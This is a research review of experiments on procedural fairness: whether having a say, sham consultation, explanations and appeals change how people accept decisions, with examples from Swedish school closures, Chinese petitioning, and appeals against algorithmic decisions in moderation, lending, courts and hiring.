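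*Process vs. Outcome?* (2022) raises a related objection to testing a participatory procedure by whether losers think it as fair as winners do, since they usually won't. A more practical test is whether losers think it fairer than they would have thought an ordinary decision by elected representatives. In twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, participants judged the participatory procedure fairer every time, even when the result went against them.

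This finding is about how fair people thought a procedure was. In most of the Swedish experiments, the procedure also changed how fair people thought it was, but it had less effect on whether they accepted the result. The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to.

### When losing makes a procedure look unfair

People who lose also tend to think less of the procedure. In the experiment on begging, the result changed how fair people judged the procedure to be by 0.258, about twice as much as the choice between a referendum and a council vote did. When an agency asks people how fairly it treated them, their answers therefore depend partly on whether they won.

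Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, found something similar in a real dispute in a wealthy Swedish suburb. The council wanted to save money by reorganising its schools, which would have affected nearly 700 children. After months of protest, it adopted a compromise that gave about half of the protesting parents what they wanted. The researchers surveyed 214 of these parents before and after the decision. Beforehand, 95% opposed the plan, and afterwards 47% were satisfied with the new policy.

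All these parents had been through the same process with the same politicians. Yet those who liked the decision were more likely to believe that the politicians had listened to them, and they became more satisfied with local democracy. The other parents' satisfaction hardly changed. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record whose school had escaped, so they used satisfaction with the decision as a stand-in for winning. Some parents may have liked the decision because they felt heard, rather than the reverse.

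People's sense of being heard depends partly on the result. If a reviewer read two applicants' letters with equal care but accepted only one applicant, the rejected applicant would be less likely than the other to believe that the reviewer had read her letter.

### Influence apart from its results

In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen (2017) tested whether people accept a decision more readily when they have some influence over it and when they get the result they want. Two survey experiments with the general population varied these factors separately. People who got the result they wanted found the decision much more acceptable. Having influence generally made no difference, although Arnesen had expected both factors to make a decision more legitimate.

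Arnesen sees this as support for "stealth democracy", the idea that citizens would rather leave decisions to others and take little part themselves. Another possible explanation is that people mostly want influence in order to get better results, and an experiment that varies the result separately takes away that benefit. That leaves only the value of influence for its own sake, which may well be small and is unlikely to be why someone appeals against a refusal of care.

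Procedure had a larger effect in *Matter of Life or Death*, a survey experiment with 1,243 people in Finland about a parliamentary decision on euthanasia. Whether people liked the decision mattered most, but they also saw the process as more legitimate when it involved experts and citizens.

### What an authority does after deciding

Nearly all of this research concerns what happens before a decision. In *It's Not Over When It's Over*, De Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2022) looked at what happens afterwards, so their study is the closest of these to a study of appeals. They argue that people reconsider a decision once it becomes official, so what the authority does at that point could matter. They identify four such actions: announcing the decision well, explaining it publicly, letting people speak about it, and reducing the harm it causes.

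*Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), a Swedish summary of the research, describes experiments about the closure of a fictional school. In the first experiment, 2,911 adults read about a closure in their own municipality, and half were asked to imagine that a friend had a child at the school. In the second, 3,704 people imagined that their own children went there. Participants gave their first reaction to the closure and then read an account of how it came about.

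The accounts differed in whether there had been a dialogue with parents before the decision, whether the politicians told those affected directly, how they explained the closure, and whether parents could influence how the municipality carried it out, for example by helping to organise school transport. Participants then said how far they accepted the process and the decision, and how much they trusted the decision makers.

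People who imagined being parents at the school were harder to win over, but their responses still clearly supported the hypotheses. They reacted better when the politicians told parents about the closure directly, when they explained what it would achieve, such as better teaching, and when parents had a say in how it was carried out. Earlier dialogue with parents also helped, but the later steps worked with or without it.

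This is encouraging for authorities that failed to consult people in time, but parents in the experiment had real influence only over something smaller than whether the school closed. The equivalent for an aged care applicant would be a say in how to use nine and a half hours of care a week, with no chance of getting more. An appeal could change the decision itself, but it may fail, and the experiments did not include people who were refused a second time.

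The findings on announcements and explanations apply more directly. De Fine Licht and colleagues observe that when people demand an explanation, local politicians often just point to earlier inquiries or insist that the process is over. The Crossans' letter, which used the phrase "after careful consideration", had much the same fault. A specific explanation can also help someone find a mistake, so it could improve both their sense of having a voice and their actual influence.

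### Accepting a decision and trusting whoever made it

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate people's view of a decision from their view of those who made it. The paper that covered the school dispute also included a survey experiment, in which Esaiasson and colleagues asked 975 Swedes to imagine that politicians were deciding whether to relax the immigration rules. In some versions the politicians had closely followed a public debate first, and in others there had been no significant debate.

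| Rating, from 0 to 10 | Effect of getting the preferred decision | Effect of politicians listening |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Willingness to comply | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Trust in the politicians | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Being listened to did little to make people like the decision, but it increased their trust and willingness to comply by over a third as much as winning did. These matter more for social stability, since a stable society needs people to put up with decisions they dislike. However, people who say they would comply with an imaginary law may not comply with a real one.

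Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust over many decisions, even if they rarely persuade people to accept a particular decision they dislike. An hour-long experiment cannot test this. The Indonesian vote is weak evidence against it, because villagers became happier with the project but not with the village head or the president. However, one vote in a separate development programme might not change anyone's opinion of the president.

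A good result doesn't always make up for a bad procedure. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *Inequality in interest group involvement and the legitimacy*, ran survey experiments in Britain, the United States and Germany about how governments consult interest groups. People found the process less legitimate when some types of group took part more than others, even when the policy matched the views of the under-represented groups.

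### Policies and personal cases

The Swedish studies deal with policies that affect many people at once, whereas a refusal of care concerns one person. Some psychologists have suggested that procedure matters less when people react collectively, for example to a tax rise, than when an official decides their own case, perhaps because people learn little from a policy about what the authority thinks of them personally, while a refusal can feel like a judgement on them. If they are right, the Swedish figures understate the effect a good hearing would have on an appellant.

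The difference may not be large. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions also found that the result had a much larger effect than the procedure, but researchers treated the result's effect as a routine check that the experiment had worked. They also cite survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which procedure made no difference when the issue was important to people. This may apply to Graham Crossan, since more care at home was extremely important to him.

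The median procedural improvement raised acceptance by 0.039 for everyone, and a favourable result raised it by 0.344 for each person who got one. If these figures carried over to individual cases, which is a big assumption, changing the result for about 11% of people would raise average acceptance as much as improving the procedure for everyone. An appeals system would achieve this by correcting roughly one wrongful refusal for every nine applicants, and those people would also get the care they needed.

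### Imagined decisions and real ones

Most of the Swedish participants only imagined their decisions, while the Indonesian villagers actually voted. The result seems to matter more in the Swedish data when the decision is imagined, even though nobody really loses anything. In two of the Swedish experiments, pupils imagined the choice between a charity and a party, and the result changed their acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53. In the nine experiments where classes made this choice with real money, it changed acceptance by between 0.11 and 0.36.

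The two imagined versions had only 57 and 65 participants, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, the result may have mattered less in the real classrooms because people overestimate how much a loss will bother them, or because they find it easier to oppose an imaginary decision than one their classmates have just made. Procedure did not matter correspondingly more in the real classrooms, where its median effect was only about 0.02.

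The stakes in a classroom are small, but real school closures have affected elections. The Loop's *School and hospital closures increase support for right-wing populist parties* reports that Danish voters moved towards these parties after closures in their area. Voting for a populist party is a lawful way to object, so this is evidence that the parties in power lost support, not of instability.

The University of Gothenburg study *Unpopular political proposals affect electoral outcomes even if not implemented* found that in Swedish elections, the leading party in a municipality lost votes both in districts where schools closed and in districts where it had withdrawn a proposal to close them. This complicates the case that results matter most, since some voters apparently held the attempt against the party even though the schools stayed open. Someone who wins an appeal may likewise resent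 having had to make one.

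## What happens when people learn that they were ignored

In the 1990 schedule experiment, students who commented on a goal that the experimenter had already set knew that their comments came too late. An authority that hides that it has already decided might get even higher ratings, but people might also find out. Researchers have studied this possibility much less than the voice effect itself.

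### The frustration effect

In the late 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger found that people can be less satisfied after having a say than after having none, which became known as the frustration effect. It appeared when people kept getting bad results despite speaking up, or when they heard from others that their treatment was unfair.

In 1979, Folger, Rosenfield, Grove and Corkran tested how other people's opinions affect satisfaction with a decision. Participants received a poor share of a reward from someone who decided how to divide it. Only some could first say what they thought would be fair, and some later learned that a peer thought the outcome unfair. Participants who had spoken were more satisfied than those who hadn't, as the voice effect predicts, except among those who learned of the peer's opinion, where the ones who had spoken were less satisfied. In an earlier experiment,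 published in 1977, Folger varied both whether participants had a say and whether their pay stayed unfairly low or gradually improved. Participants whose pay improved, and who could suppose that speaking had worked, saw having a say much more favorably.

Menke (1990) suggests in *Voice Content* that people who speak and see no effect may come to regard the procedure as a "sham". The raised hopes that Hildreth and colleagues found could make this worse by leaving optimistic people more disappointed, though we can't tell from their experiments how the losers felt.

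Other experiments did not find a frustration effect. Menke cites one by Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick in which having a say made a procedure seem fairer by about the same amount whether people had much or little control over the decision. Menke also asked 104 students to imagine being package sorters at a delivery company who were about to comment on their performance appraisal. The students thought the procedure was fairer when they believed employees' comments had some effect, and when the manager treated the employee well.

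The frustration effect is probably the exception. Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples and found that a fair procedure generally improves people's reactions more when the result is bad than when it is good. Folger's findings may differ because his participants knew more. Someone who loses once can't tell whether the decision maker ignored her or listened and disagreed, but Folger's participants had either seen a run of bad results or heard the opinion of someone in a similar position.

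### Whom people blame

People who get a bad result often look for an explanation. An unfair procedure can give them one other than their own failings, according to *Sometimes Unfair Procedures Have Nice Aspects* (van den Bos, Bruins and colleagues, 1999). A fair procedure takes this excuse away, and *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations* (Brockner, Heuer and colleagues) argues that it makes people's opinion of themselves depend more on whether they won.

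An aged care applicant who thinks she lost a careful review may conclude that her case was weak or that she explained it badly. If she later learns that nobody read her letter, she can blame the agency instead. The discovery could make her feel better about herself but much angrier with the agency.

However, some people may already expect an authority to ignore them. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, report two experiments in which having a say made less difference to people whose outcomes depended heavily on the authority. They suggest that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. If this is also true outside the laboratory, sham voice may be least effective on the people who most depend on the authority, such as those who can't eat without help.

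### Staff who thought their managers weren't listening

Most people never get proof that someone ignored them, so they rely on impressions. In one survey, 137 staff at a Dutch healthcare organisation rated how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their managers disregarded what they said, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their teams. The researchers treated the combination of opportunity and disregard as perceived sham voice.

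Employees who felt more strongly that managers asked for their views without intending to consider them ("sham voice") tended to speak up less (B = −0.21), and those who spoke up less tended to have more conflict with colleagues (B = −0.29). The researchers suggest that frustrated employees turn on each other because confronting a manager is risky, but they did not test this.

The figure of −0.21 is the change in the benefit of an opportunity to speak for each one-unit rise in perceived disregard. At an average level of disregard, each additional unit of opportunity went with 0.30 units more speaking up. At one unit above average, the increase would be 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, which is still positive. (This assumes that the researchers set average disregard to zero, as is usual in this kind of analysis.) Offering people a say was therefore less useful where they thought managers ignored them,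 but the result doesn't show that they would have been better off with no say at all, which Folger's effect would require.

Few of the staff seem to have felt badly ignored. Their average rating for disregard was 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 7. Fourteen managers answered the same questions and reported more disregard, with an average of 2.50. The researchers concluded that managers deceived staff more often than staff realised. That may be true, but 14 people is a small group, and managers may have counted suggestions they rejected for good reasons as disregard. The questions also covered only whether managers used people's input, not whether they had ever intended to, so the answers can't distinguish sham voice from a busy manager's neglect.

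A single survey like this can show that certain perceptions occur together in one organisation, but not which came first. People in a quarrelsome team may stop speaking up because of the quarrels, or a bad manager could cause both the silence and the conflict. Only 42% of the staff who received the survey completed it, and people convinced that management ignores staff opinions have little reason to fill in a staff survey, so they may be underrepresented.

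### Giving up

In two experiments with 654 people in total, *Voice in the Void* (Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who speak up repeatedly without success develop learned helplessness, a state in which people have learned that nothing they do makes a difference and stay passive even when acting would help. The experiments could establish the order of events because the researchers decided in advance who would fail to have an effect.

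In the first experiment, 339 students at a French university could suggest up to ten improvements on each of four topics, such as exam conditions. After each topic, some students read that the researchers had examined their suggestions and would not use them. Others read that the researchers would use them, and a third group got no verdict. The messages did not depend on the quality of the suggestions. At the end, everyone could choose whether to comment on a fifth topic. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 315 American retail workers, who commented on their working conditions.

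| | Always rejected | Always accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' feeling of helplessness (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 2.73 | 2.79 |
| Retail workers' feeling of helplessness (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 2.29 | 2.53 |
| Students who started and reached the final analysis | 20% | 33% | 29% |

In both experiments, people whose suggestions the researchers had always rejected were less willing to comment on the fifth topic. The effect was modest, and weaker among the retail workers. The students also made about one fewer suggestion after the first rejection, although the later pattern was less clear. The retail workers kept making suggestions at the same rate. Andrieu and colleagues think the workers did so because they were being paid and may have worried about losing the money.

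More of the rejected students dropped out (last row of the table), which makes the students' results harder to interpret. Those who left may have been the ones who felt most strongly that continuing was pointless. If so, the students who remained were unusually persistent, and the experiment understated how many people give up. But the uneven dropout also means the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

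It is also doubtful whether this was learned helplessness. Several of the helplessness questions were about whether people's suggestions had seemed to influence the selection, and the rejected participants could truthfully answer that theirs hadn't. They may have declined the fifth topic simply because, after four rejections, they sensibly expected another. To show helplessness in the full sense, the researchers would have needed to make speaking up effective again and see whether people still stayed silent.

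The messages also said that the researchers had considered the suggestions, so these people learned that they had no influence, but not that anyone had deceived them. Discovering that the process was a sham might make people angrier and less passive. The experience also lasted only about 15 minutes, whereas an appeal can take months.

Even so, the results suggest that judging an appeals system by the number of complaints can be misleading. Some of the Australian aged care applicants who withdrew their requests for review may have got what they needed another way, and others may have stopped believing that a review would help, but the statistics would not distinguish between the two groups.

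### Petitioners in Beijing

People in China who believe that local officials have wronged them can complain to higher authorities, and many take their complaints to Beijing. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien, 2012) examines a wave of such petitions that began in 2003. China's new leaders, Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, had presented themselves as champions of people left behind by economic reform. In the summer of 2003, registrations at the State Bureau of Letters and Visits, the main petition office, rose nearly 60% from the year before, and in 2004 they rose another 58%. Police officials estimated that about a quarter of a million people were seeking a hearing during much of the wave.

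Petitioners typically waited several days for a registration form. They then had a short interview and received a referral, usually to a government office back home. Some local officials dismissed these referrals as waste paper. Petition offices also often passed complaints to the officials the petitioners had accused, which could lead to retaliation.

Some petitioners did get compensation, so the system was not entirely a sham. Li and colleagues also cite a study of 644 cases in which petitioning at a high level made an effective procedural response much more likely. But someone turned away by one ministry after another can't easily tell whether the system is a sham or just overloaded.

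Many disappointed petitioners gave up, as some of the students did. Others tried to embarrass the government by climbing lamp posts in Tiananmen Square or wearing shirts with the word "wronged" on them. In 2004 four men from Hanyuan county in Sichuan visited 23 ministries about compensation for people displaced by a dam. Only one ministry replied formally, and it said the matter was outside its jurisdiction. The men went home and started a large protest that eventually turned violent.

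By the end of 2008, the number of petitioners living in Beijing had fallen by about two-thirds from its 2004 level, mostly because of repression. The central government had pressed local officials to stop disruptive petitioning, so they intercepted and detained petitioners and bribed staff in Beijing to delete registrations. The official figures improved even though the government had not dealt with most of the grievances.

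### What petitioning did to trust

Lianjiang Li, who co-wrote that study, has spent about 25 years researching whether Chinese people trust the central leadership ("the Center"). He distinguishes trust in its intention to protect ordinary people from trust in its capacity to make local officials obey. In *Political Trust in Rural China*, he found that many villagers believed the Center meant well but doubted that it could get its policies carried out. That combination gives a government some protection when a petition fails, because the petitioner can blame local officials for disobeying.

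The protection is limited. According to Li's *Political Trust and Petitioning in the Chinese Countryside* (2008), petitioning tended to weaken both kinds of trust. People who distrusted the Center's commitment were also more inclined towards more assertive political action.

Yet in interviews for *The Magnitude and Resilience of Trust in the Center* (2013), petitioners in Beijing often kept some trust in the Center. Some decided that the authorities who had let them down weren't really part of it. Others still believed in its good intentions after losing confidence in its abilities. This is compatible with a fall in average trust. The interviews may also overstate how often trust survives, because petitioners who had lost all hope were presumably more likely to have gone home.

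The remaining trust doesn't necessarily keep people quiet. Believing that higher authorities will listen can apparently give people the confidence to challenge local ones. *Political Trust in China* (Li, 2025) reports that people who trusted the central government's commitment but not its capacity were more likely to join a collective petition, while those who trusted neither were more likely to join a disruptive demonstration. *Local Government Violence and Rights Struggles in Contemporary Rural China*, the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of research by Li that it funded, adds that people with more trust in the central government were more likely to lead protests against corrupt or abusive local authorities.

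Much of this evidence is correlational. Petitioning may reduce trust, but people who already distrust officials may also behave differently. A serious injustice could also cause both the petition and the distrust. Li acknowledges this problem in the 2025 book and suggests that surveys covering several years could help.

### How long a sham can pay off

The Chinese government could detain people who complained too much, but most organisations can't, so they have more reason to worry about people learning that they were ignored. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how quickly the risk could grow.

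Suppose that sham voice raises a person's fairness rating by *b* points, compared with no voice, as long as she doesn't detect it. If she does, her rating falls *c* points below what it would have been with no voice. If *p* is the probability that she has found out, the expected effect is:

(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *c* = *b* − *p* × (*b* + *c*)

This is zero when *p* = *b*/(*b* + *c*). The authority breaks even at a 50% probability of discovery if the gain and the loss are the same size, and at 25% if the loss is three times the gain.

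Suppose that the person deals with the authority repeatedly and has a 5% chance of discovering the sham at each decision. The probability that she has found out by decision *n* is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 48.7% at the 13th decision and 51.2% at the 14th. If the loss equals the gain, the 14th decision is the first at which the sham is expected to make the procedure seem less fair than having no voice. If the loss is three times the gain, this happens at the 6th.

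The result depends most on the assumption that people don't forget. Once the person discovers the sham, she applies the full penalty to every later decision. If she judged each decision on its own, the probability would stay at 5% and the sham would stay worthwhile indefinitely. The calculation also uses a constant chance of discovery. In practice she might grow more suspicious with every failure, or be so trusting that she never notices.

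It also matters whether the authority cares about the latest decision or the total. Each of the first 13 decisions produces an expected gain, and if gains and losses are equal in size, the later losses don't outweigh those gains until the 30th decision. A manager who expects to change jobs before then might consider this worthwhile.

But people also find out from each other. If 14 applicants each face one decision, and any who found out would tell the rest, the probability that they all find out is the same 51.2%. An agency with thousands of applicants would reach that probability almost immediately. Folger's finding about peers suggests that hearing about someone else's experience can be enough to change how people feel about their own.

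Nobody has measured *b* and *c* for the same people making real decisions. Honest authorities face a related risk, because people sometimes wrongly suspect a sham, particularly if nobody tells them what happened to their comments.

The calculation also compares sham voice with no voice, although an authority could offer openly non-binding voice instead. In the 1990 experiment, that raised fairness ratings by 0.72 points compared with no voice, while voice before the decision raised them by 1.27. Suppose that an undetected sham also raises ratings by 1.27 points, and that discovery leaves them 1.27 points below the no-voice level. With a 5% chance of discovery at each decision, the sham's expected rating would be lower than that of openly non-binding voice from the fifth decision onwards. This probably overstates the sham's benefit, since the students who spoke before the decision also got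 an apparent concession, which an authority that ignores every comment would have to fake.

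## Experiments on appeals against algorithmic decisions

In most of the experiments described so far, people made the decisions. Since about 2020, researchers have also tested whether a chance to object improves people's opinion of algorithmic decisions. Appeals made no difference in one large experiment, raised fairness ratings in another and strongly affected which system people chose in a third. Much of this research predates 2025, and the algorithms in it mostly score or sort people.

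### Social media posts and loans

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on appeals against content moderation, in which a social media platform decides what users may post. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. Participants rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the algorithm's decisions were, and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeals improved these ratings, which surprised the researchers.

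The appeals people wrote suggest a reason. They disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the platform's moderation goals, its use of automation and its inconsistent enforcement. An appeal can at best reverse one decision, which does not address those other complaints. Someone who thinks that Facebook "does what it wants" therefore has little reason to value an appeal process.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a fictional process for approving holiday or home loans. The descriptions varied in whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human checked the algorithm for mistakes and whether applicants could contest the decision. People rated the procedure as fairer when applicants could contest the decision, and rated the lender as informing applicants more fairly when it gave an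 explanation. There was no evidence that human oversight or the purpose of the loan affected either rating.

The questionnaire may explain part of the effect of contestability. Researchers usually measure procedural fairness by asking about several criteria, including voice, influence over the result, consistency, lack of bias and whether mistakes can be corrected. Someone who has just read that applicants can appeal will presumably agree that the lender can correct its mistakes, and that answer alone raises the total score. But people could still give low ratings for voice and influence when the lender offered an appeal. They seem to have noticed the appeal without feeling that it gave applicants much say.

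The finding on human oversight is also less clear than it looks. Yurrita and colleagues found signs that a human checker made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias, which could have cancelled out any benefit. With 267 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. In their comments, participants wanted human involvement but also a quick decision, and they wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances but also to treat everyone alike.

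### Decisions by companies

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys in which people rated short descriptions of decisions that companies made by algorithm. The descriptions varied in the importance of the decision, the safeguards the company offered, the outcome and the information the algorithm used.

Notices telling people about the algorithm generally didn't make its decisions seem more legitimate, and neither did impact statements, in which a company assesses the effects of its system. An appeal process could help, specifically when the decision had a bad outcome. Even then, most of the benefit disappeared if the algorithm had relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

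One would expect this if people see an appeal as a way to correct a misapplied rule. Someone whom a bank turned down because of her race objects to the bank using race at all, so checking that it recorded her race correctly wouldn't address her complaint.

Martin and Waldman asked about legitimacy broadly, as whether a decision is proper and appropriate by society's standards. A customer can think a lender behaved properly without feeling any duty towards it, so these surveys are weak evidence of whether an appeal makes people more willing to obey a government.

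### Hearings before an AI judge

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments with American participants that tested whether speaking to a machine can count as being heard. This question applies to appeals as well as to hearings held before a decision.

In the first experiment, 1,710 people each read about a man called John Smith, who was denied a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The accounts varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided his case, whether he had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply. When an algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm also assessed his credibility and emotions. The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 people.

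| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment (scale of 1 to 7) | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Reasoning that people can follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together raised fairness ratings by about as much as using an algorithm lowered them. Participants therefore rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

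Giving people a hearing before an algorithm can offset its lower ratings only if the human judge it is compared with doesn't hold one. Hearings also improved the ratings of human judges, by 0.36 points compared with 0.23 for algorithms, although that difference could be due to chance. A court that replaced its judges with an algorithm and kept the rest of its procedure would therefore still face the full gap in ratings. Offsetting the gap is more relevant to an agency whose officials decide from the file alone, since it might be able to afford automated hearings but not human ones.

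The kind of case mattered more than who decided it. In the first experiment, people rated a human arbitrator who refused the refund about 3.6 out of 7 for fairness, and a human judge who imposed the maximum sentence about 5.0. Perhaps they thought a bank robber deserved to lose and a dissatisfied customer didn't. If so, their opinion of the result influenced their opinion of the procedure, even though they had nothing at stake.

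Chen and colleagues also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower in the bail case. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness explained 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision maker understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a good opportunity to voice his arguments explained only 2%. The researchers suggest that the gap could shrink or even reverse as people learn that algorithms are accurate.

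The hearing clearly raised fairness ratings, but voice explained only 2% of the gap in those ratings between the human judge and the algorithm because John had a hearing in about half of the cases with each. People therefore had little reason to think he had much more voice with one than with the other. The percentages rest on the strong assumption, which the researchers acknowledge, that no unmeasured attitude affected both people's beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings.

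Smaller experiments on work have also found a voice effect with computers. In *Let the user have a say* (Hellwig, Buchholz and colleagues, 2022), a system decided how many temperature scales each of 138 participants had to monitor in a final round of work. Those who could say how many they wanted thought the system was fairer. This is one of the few experiments in which participants faced the consequences of the algorithm's decision, although the burden was small.

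Two later studies of imagined workplace decisions, with 108 people each, compared human and computer decision makers. *Control! Why employees should have a voice in automated decision-making* (Hellwig, Schmid-Palzer and Maier, 2025) reports that having a voice in the decision increased trust and satisfaction with the process for both kinds of decision maker, and that perceived control helped explain why. These results match those of the 1990 schedule experiment, but neither that experiment nor the later studies could separate the effect of feeling in control from that of feeling respected.

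Better reasons can have a similar effect without a hearing. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 people in Germany read about official decisions on refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. They saw either no reasons, a bare statement that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or an explanation of how the criteria applied to the particular person.

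The individual explanations made decisions seem fairer than general criteria or no reasons did. They raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between the two.

### How much job seekers value an appeal

If people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this with 1,919 job seekers in the United States in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*. Each job seeker saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the systems' features, including the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

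| Change to the hiring system | Increase in how often people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the decision with help from AI | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

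The appeal was a human review after a rejection. It was popular, but its value hardly changed with the error rate. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 percentage points as negligible, and the result also held under a stricter limit of 3 points.

A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points raised choices by 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each percentage point. Suppose that people expected an appeal to correct half of all wrongful rejections. It would then correct 5 percentage points of them in the most accurate system and 15 in the least accurate, so its value should rise from about 7 points to about 21. That increase of 14 points is well outside the limits. (These averages aren't exact exchange rates, so the numbers are only a guide.)

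Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, for example as a sign of respect. They note that applicants might instead doubt that an error-prone company's appeals work, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

Self-interest could also explain this result. Applicants may want a second chance at the job whether or not the first decision was a mistake. The stated error rate covers only qualified people whom the system wrongly rejected, and someone who suspects she is underqualified could still hope that a human reviewer would like her. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people want appeals only to correct errors, but weaker evidence against the instrumental explanation, that people want appeals to get the outcome they prefer.

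The study also asked participants about AI hiring in general. On average, they rated their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24 out of 5, but its legitimacy at 2.85. About 8% had a low opinion of its legitimacy and still intended to apply. People who need a job can't always avoid a hiring procedure they dislike, so an employer that receives many applications can't infer that applicants accept how it hires.

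### Why people prefer human reviewers

The appeal in Wang's study promised a human reviewer, which may partly explain its popularity. In a 2022 paper, Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso studied the preference for human reviewers directly by comparing different kinds of review for algorithmic decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, rejected borrowers in that study cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who the reviewer was.

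People generally prefer a human reviewer. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that this is because they want control over the process to improve their chances, and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a stronger general desire for control over their lives also more strongly preferred human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence the review and make sure the reviewer understood them.

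This fits the instrumental explanation, but people who like control may also want it for its own sake. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much. Having a human reviewer might similarly make people feel they have more control than they do.

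Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 people on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human looked at an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly in some other groups. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 people, also found that participants rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like decisions by a human alone.

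These findings seem to conflict with the loan experiment, in which human oversight had no clear effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the human's role differed. In the loan experiment the human only supervised the algorithm, whereas in their study the human made the decision, as in the 2026 experiments on judges. People may care more about who has the authority to decide than about whether a human checks the algorithm.

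But people don't seem to care much about what the human decision maker can see. Job seekers in Wang's study chose between two arrangements with a human decision maker. In one, the AI made suggestions and the human could look at every application. In the other, the AI first removed some applicants, whom the human would never see. The job seekers preferred the first by only 3 percentage points, and this preference didn't increase with the number of wrongful rejections.

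An authority could therefore raise its fairness ratings by hiring someone to approve whatever the algorithm recommends, while giving the people it makes decisions about almost no additional influence. More active human involvement doesn't always improve decisions either. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 people in which human involvement made participants more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations but made the resulting decisions less accurate.

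### Why the results conflict

Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain on the use of AI in welfare decisions. Welfare recipients were more sceptical than other people, and a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome their opposition. People who weren't on welfare overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Surveys of the general public may therefore overstate how much an appeals system would reassure its users.

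The studies also asked people to do different things.

| Study | What participants did | What the researchers measured | Effect of an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Contested moderation decisions | Fairness, accountability, trustworthiness and control | No improvement |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Read about a fictional lender | Procedural fairness | Higher ratings |
| Martin and Waldman | Read about companies' decisions | Legitimacy | Could raise ratings after bad outcomes |
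| Wang and colleagues | Chose between imaginary hiring systems | Choice of system | More people chose the system |
| Max Planck Society | Answered questions about AI in welfare | Trust in AI | Slightly higher trust |

Reading that an appeal exists takes no effort, but Wang and colleagues point out that real appeals involve delay, effort and uncertain results. Participants in the moderation experiment had to write something. Avery and Quiñones's exercise suggests that this effort could matter, since the people who gave the lowest fairness ratings had spoken a lot to no effect.

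The losses were also mostly imaginary, since nobody in the loan or hiring studies lost money or a real job. People with more at stake might value appeals more, because they have more reason to want a second chance, but they also have more reason to be angry if the appeal fails. An experiment that ends before participants learn the result of their appeal can measure how hopeful they are, but not how angry they would be if they lost.

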